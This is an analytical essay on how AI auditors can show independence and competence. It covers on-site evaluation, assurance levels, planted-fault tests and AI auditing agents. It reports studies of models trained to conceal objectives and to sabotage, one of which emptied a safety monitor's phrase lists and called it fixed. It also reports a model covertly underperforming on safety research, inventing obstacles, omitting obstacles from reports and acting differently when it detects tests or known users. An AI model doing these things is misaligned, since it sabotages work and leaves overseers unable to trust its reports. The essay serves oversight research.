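An evaluator on site could learn things that a visitor would miss. Developers use some models internally before release, or without ever releasing them, and a resident evaluator could observe that use. An evaluator who attends meetings could see which warnings managers ignored and which tests they dropped to meet a deadline. Developers would also find it much harder to stage good behaviour all year than for a scheduled visit. Factories in Gujarat, for example, knew when the auditor was coming and could run their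 filters that day.

But closeness can make people less impartial. The psychologist Max Bazerman and co-authors, cited by Duflo and colleagues, argue that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results count against a very strong version of this claim, since auditors reported much more honestly when the incentives changed. However, those auditors spent only about three days a year at each factory. An evaluator who eats lunch with the engineers every day has more reason to believe their explanations, and more to lose socially by stopping a launch the engineers have worked on for a year.

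The evaluator may also come to depend on the developer's staff to understand a new model, because the model is complicated and the people who built it can answer questions fastest. In time the evaluator may do little more than pass on what the engineers say. Rotating evaluators regularly would limit this, but each newcomer would need months to learn how the company works. A workable compromise might be to keep a team on site, replace a third of it each year, and have people who have never worked there repeat some of its tests.

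The same questions about choice, pay and access arise for evaluators who work inside an AI company. A company that can ask for a particular evaluator's removal has much the same power as one that can refuse to renew an auditor's contract. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a legal right of access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need, and would require them to state in each report any important limit on their access. An on-site evaluator would need at least that much, and an employer whose income does not depend on the company's goodwill.

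### Competence and the choice of regulator

Dishonesty was the main problem in Gujarat, because measuring pollution is a standard technique and the firms that filed misleading readings under the old rules filed much more accurate ones under the new rules. An honest AI auditor, however, may not know how to find a hidden danger. She can run every test she knows, find nothing, and report that the model is safe. Another team that repeats the same inadequate tests will confirm her result.

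AI auditing also requires unusually varied skills. In their guidelines, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues mention privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, biased outputs and physical safety, and also advise auditors to examine a company's internal incentives. Under the FRONTIER Act, an auditor could hire specialists for part of an assessment but would remain responsible for the whole. The auditor would then have to recognise good specialists in fields it does not know.

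Random assignment can even make this problem worse. A developer's engineers often know better than any official which auditors are good, so a developer that sincerely wants to find its model's faults will choose well. Suppose half of the licensed auditors are competent, a sincere developer picks a competent one 90% of the time, and an insincere developer never does. Random assignment gives every developer a 50% chance of a competent auditor, so free choice produces more competent audits overall if more than five in nine developers are sincere. But the public may still prefer random assignment, because free choice gives the worst audits to the developers the public has most reason to worry about.

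A regulator could still use some of what sincere developers know about auditors by drawing three names, publishing them, and letting the developer reject one, with reasons. Insincere developers would reject the toughest auditor, but they would still face one of the other two. Licensing only competent auditors would be best, if the regulator can test their skill.

The regulator must also act on what it learns. Gujarat's board reviewed audits mostly as a formality, because it believed they were inaccurate. Companies asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the board never followed them up. Yet the board often issued penalties when it had evidence it trusted, which is presumably why factories polluted less once auditors began to tell the truth. California cannot yet order a developer to shut down a dangerous model. Unless it can do that or impose some other serious penalty, an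 accurate audit might change little.

Someone also has to choose the regulator. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the official who licenses auditors, and expert panels could advise on whom to license. In California, an elected governor oversees the agency. Neither a president nor a governor is likely to know much about testing AI models, and both may want AI companies' investment or political support. Officials can also be too hostile to a company, and could use licensing to punish an auditor who clears a model that the government dislikes.

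Non-experts can nevertheless check much of what a regulator does. They can find out who pays the auditors, whether the draw was public, how many results a second team repeated and how often the two teams disagreed. A journalist could collect these facts without being able to test a model. Outsiders have a much harder time telling whether the regulator licensed the right people. Voters can dismiss a governor whose agency chose bad auditors, but only if they find out that the auditors were bad.

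## Can an AI auditor show its competence to outsiders?

To judge an AI auditor's competence, an outsider can look for the five indirect signs Goldman lists. As of late 2026, most of these signs are weaker evidence about an AI auditor than about a surgeon, and several groups are trying to provide better signs.

### Published reasoning and agreement

An outsider can at least check whether a report explains how the auditor reached its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that published accounts of outside testing often left out the methods, and sometimes the evaluator's name. Developers' own reports have similar gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes two Stanford researchers on the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, the document that is supposed to describe its tests. For one test of how often the model makes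 things up, the card did not give the number of questions, which readers need to judge how precise the result is. If a model fails 2 questions out of 20, its true failure rate could plausibly be from 1% to 32%. If it fails 200 out of 2,000, the range is about 9% to 11%.

Some details will stay secret for good reasons. Under Dario Amodei's plan for evaluators inside Anthropic, the company could redact material that is proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Readers cannot tell from a redacted paragraph whether the company removed it for a permitted reason or because it was unfavourable.

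Agreement among auditors is hard for outsiders to interpret because auditors seldom run the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through a target's software suppliers in simulations. Both results may be correct, since the tests differed. A novice who counts opinions would find one on each side, and would need to know a lot about hacking to decide which test is closer to real use.

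In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more informative arrangement, in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. They published both sets of results on the same day (OpenAI and Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Praise from a rival that used different methods is better evidence than praise from a second firm that the developer hired. Still, each company had some reason to be polite, because the other was about to publish findings about its models.

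### Credentials and interests

*AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* (Faveri, Auld and Renckens, 2024) warned that organisations competing to certify AI auditors might lower their standards to offer certificates faster and more cheaply. Two associations were already certifying AI auditors. BSI (2025), the British national standards body, said that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance, that many of them also developed AI, and that the market risked becoming a "wild west". BSI has an interest here, because it sells certification and was announcing a standard for certifiers.

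That standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, applies to bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO/IEC (2025) defines such a system as the elements of an organisation that set its policies, objectives and processes for developing, providing or using AI. A certifier may not advise its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and it may not carry out their internal audits under another name. It must have insurance or an equivalent, and its staff must meet technical requirements and show their knowledge and experience. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to decide which certifiers to approve.

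A certificate from an approved certifier is decent evidence that a company has procedures for managing AI and that a trained person with no consulting contract checked them. It is not evidence that any particular model is safe, because a company can follow its procedures and still release an unsafe model. Burgman's experts also relied on knowledge and experience when they rated one another, and their ratings were a poor guide to who got the answers right.

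Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, gave Krywko a criterion that outsiders could apply more easily. He says an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team, because it cannot audit a role that none of its members could fill. A journalist could compare the two teams' staff lists to find missing roles, but could not judge whether the people listed are competent.

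An auditor's interests are only partly visible, because its accounts show who pays it but not how much it depends on developers for access.

### Why a clean record proves little

A track record, the best of Goldman's signs, is nearly useless here if it consists of clean reports. Suppose one model in ten has a serious fault. A competent auditor finds 90% of these faults and an incompetent one finds 10%, and neither raises false alarms. Each missed fault has a 5% chance of causing a visible disaster within a year.

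The competent auditor then issues a clean report that is followed by a quiet year for 91% of models, compared with almost 99% for the incompetent auditor. This combination is therefore slight evidence of incompetence, because bad auditors give more clean reports. An outsider who ignores this difference and counts only the quiet year after each clean report would need about 170 such years to double the odds that the auditor is competent.

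A confirmed fault is much better evidence. The competent auditor finds one in 9% of models and the incompetent auditor in 1%, so each confirmed fault multiplies by nine the odds that the auditor is competent. But auditors usually work under confidential contracts, and a developer that fixes a fault before release may never mention it. Chiodo's 30 audits show that he has experience, but the public cannot look up what he found or missed.

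### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want every audit to carry a label showing how much confidence it can support. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives their January 2026 estimates of when each would be possible.

| Level | Time and access | What a reader can conclude | What the auditor could still miss | When possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, mostly using the model from outside | One system has no glaring faults | Anything the company hides, and abilities that take skill to bring out | Already |
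| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the model's workings | The company does what it says in the areas examined | Undisclosed systems and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access | Claims about the whole company are very likely true | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
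| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company complied even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Perhaps late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues estimate very roughly that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend that all developers of the most capable systems meet AAL-1 and that the leading companies soon meet AAL-2. They cite METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models as an early example of AAL-1. AAL-4 is meant for cases like an agreement between the United States and China, in which each side expects the other to cheat.

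The AAL labels would stop readers from mistaking three weeks of outside testing for an assessment of a whole company. But they mainly describe how much an auditor could see, and an incompetent team with full access for three years may still not know what to look for. Brundage and colleagues do ask for accredited auditors from AAL-2 upwards, but an AAL-3 audit still rests on the assumption that at least one auditor is honest and competent, which is what outsiders wanted to find out.

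### Does an auditor of auditors end the regress?

To deal with this, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the body that Congress created after Enron. It would set standards, subject to the government's final approval. They also want companies, insurers and philanthropists to pay for independent studies of how good audits are, and to publish the results.

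Like a medical board, a body that accredits AI auditors would leave outsiders with less to judge. But the body would still have to recognise good auditors, and the government would have to recognise good standards. Putting one body in charge also makes auditors more likely to share errors. If it requires a test that doesn't work, all accredited auditors will run that test and agree with one another. Without a common standard, one of them might have tried something else and found the fault.

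So the proposal moves the regress up a level. A result that people can see without having the expert's skill could end the regress, or nearly end it, as when an eclipse happens at the time an astronomer predicted. An overseer might produce such a result by giving auditors problems with known answers, but never by only reading their paperwork.

### Tests with planted faults

Airports test their baggage screeners by sending through bags with imitation weapons. Researchers can test an AI auditor in a similar way, by training a fault into a model and seeing whether the auditor finds it. Because the researchers know what fault they planted, anyone can tell whether the auditor passed. With the two auditors imagined above, each planted fault that an auditor finds multiplies the odds that it is competent by nine. The examiner can also plant a fault in every model instead of waiting for the one model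 in ten that has a fault of its own.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a test on people in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers earned rewards, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri and colleagues report. In a different test that year, auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify the ones that were hiding their abilities.

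Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether Anthropic's pre-release audit would catch a model trying to harm the company. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, such as by deleting data, and added two versions without this training. An AI auditing system produced about 2,100 conversations with the five models. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

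The auditor correctly judged whether each of the five models was a saboteur. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right about 3% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but this was one auditor on one occasion. The saboteurs also made no special effort to hide. In one conversation, a saboteur that was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases and reported that the monitor was fixed.

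This test included sound models, as any test of an auditor should, because an auditor who condemned every model would otherwise get full marks. A test should also include many faults, because an auditor who finds 8 out of 10 may have a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

### How well AI systems do as auditors

Researchers know more about how AI systems perform on these tests than about how people do, because they can repeat a test with fresh copies of an AI system, whereas a person would remember the answer. The scores in the table's first three rows come from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025).

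| Test | AI auditor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden objective that three of four human teams found | One AI investigator | Succeeds in 13% of runs |
| The same | Many investigators that pool their findings | Succeeds in 42% of runs |
| Ten planted behaviours | A system that holds hundreds of conversations, which a person then reviews | Finds 7 of 10 |
| AuditBench, 56 models | An investigator that can only chat with the model | Succeeds in 35.5% of runs |
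| AuditBench | The same investigator with the best of 12 extra tools | Succeeds in 58% of runs |
| Three saboteurs and two other models | The auditing system without the human researcher | Exposes 1 of 3 saboteurs |

In the last test, the AI system almost always flagged the other two saboteurs' sabotage in its notes on single conversations, but left it out of its final report. The sabotage was also hard to see in the average scores, which included many smaller oddities. Treutlein and colleagues found the evidence by having a person read the most suspicious conversations. A customer who received only the system's summary would have cleared both saboteurs.

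Better access did not always help either. In Anthropic's tests, tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data were crucial to finding the hidden objective. But in AuditBench, the most successful tools worked from outside, using a helper model to write many prompts for the target. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools for looking inside made the investigator slightly worse on the models with the strongest training against confessing. One tool meant to make targets more honest led them to admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time on these.

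The investigator in AuditBench was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one would probably score higher. However, the scoring was lenient. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. An auditor who had read the published list of 14 planted behaviours could name ten at random, without examining the model, and succeed 71% of the time, which is a higher rate than the investigator achieved with the best tool.

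AuditBench still works as a research tool, since the investigator did not have the list, but an official could not use it to license auditors. An examiner would have to plant new faults each time and keep them secret. Anthropic acknowledges a milder form of this problem, because it developed and tested its investigator on the same game.

### How far planted faults resemble real ones

An outsider who trusts these scores also has to trust that the planted faults are like the ones that matter, and Anthropic concedes that they may not be. Researchers usually plant a fault by training the model briefly on examples or descriptions of it, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small and readable part of the model's workings. A fault that arises as a side effect of months of ordinary training may be spread more thinly and be harder to find. AuditBench's results depended heavily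 on how the faults were planted. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51% of runs on the easiest kind of model and 22% on the hardest. Both kinds had the same 14 behaviours, and nobody knows which is more like a model with a real fault.

In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed a real fault in GPT-6 Astra, which was oddly unhelpful with research on AI safety. It abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. One project, on measuring sabotage by models, made no progress for days until the researchers switched to another model.

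OpenAI published its investigation in November as "Covert underperformance on safety research tasks". In the main experiment, described in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, the researchers made two versions of the same programming tasks, changing only the names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version, while Sol showed almost no difference. Astra's gap only fell from 6 points to 4.7 when the researchers left out the cases where it openly refused or decided in its written reasoning to hold back. The gap fell to 0.75 when they left out every case in which that reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt.

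OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research as a strategy, and thinks excessive caution is the most likely explanation for its underperformance. Many of the tasks sounded alarming, such as training a model to evade monitoring. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, replied that an aligned model would have told the user that it did not want to help.

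Unlike most planted faults, this one can't be identified from a single piece of work, because a model that completes few items may just have found the task hard. To tell 10% from 16% with reasonable confidence, an auditor would need roughly 500 grading items in each version, and would first have to think of comparing the versions. Treutlein and colleagues had warned in January that subtle underperformance might show up only in averages, and that their AI auditing systems did not investigate averages effectively. OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly missed the fault too. The people who caught it were trying to get work done with the model and had another model to compare it with.

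Astra's behaviour is also a reason for caution about using such a model as an auditor, since auditing is itself safety research. If an AI auditor skips tests it tends to avoid and doesn't disclose this, its report will still look clean. OpenAI's next models may be worse in this respect. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from reports on their work.

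Planting faults for the auditor to find offers some protection, because an auditor that holds back will miss them, whatever its reasons. The examiner would have to hide them among real audits, since the auditor might otherwise work hard only when it suspected a test. A firm could also run the same audit with models from two developers, since these are less likely to share the same scruples than two models from one developer.

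### Models that recognise the auditor

An auditor can also fail because the model behaves differently for auditors than for everyone else. Transformer reported in September that Astra mentioned being tested far more often than Sol did, and that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this weakened its own results. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, ten competent auditors will all make the same mistake of clearing it.

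Models can react to who the user is as well as to the test. In *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study from the AI research nonprofit Transluce, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 user identities. A quarter were well-known people in AI, a quarter were invented colleagues of theirs, and the rest were celebrities and ordinary Americans. Claude got the name and a few details from the user's email address and stored notes, as models often do in real use.

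With the well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had said, and it marked other answers slightly more harshly. Some individuals made a large difference. With Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic, that confidence was 5 points lower, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to do so. Of 24 models from several companies, 22 reported less confidence to Askell than to ordinary users.

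None of this was obviously harmful, and nobody seems to have trained the models to do it. But if a model knows an auditor's name, it may behave differently for the auditor than it does for the public. Reading the model's reasoning would not reveal this, because the newest GPT and Claude models hardly ever mention in it who the user is, even when the user's identity changes their answers.

The simplest remedy is for auditors to work under ordinary names and repeat some tests under several different names. Chiodo went further, telling Krywko that auditors must sample what a model does when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such samples don't help people anticipate new problems. Auditors can combine the two methods by using samples of real use to check whether the model behaves as it did in the tests.

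An examiner can also test whether an auditor would notice this kind of fault. One behaviour planted in AuditBench is giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everybody else normally. The AI investigator rarely discovered it by chatting with the target. When it had a tool that made the target write the user's side of the conversation, the target produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator followed up the clue. It then found the fault in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker training against confessing. The tool worked because such users had appeared in the target's training examples, so it might not expose a model that picked up the same habit some other way.
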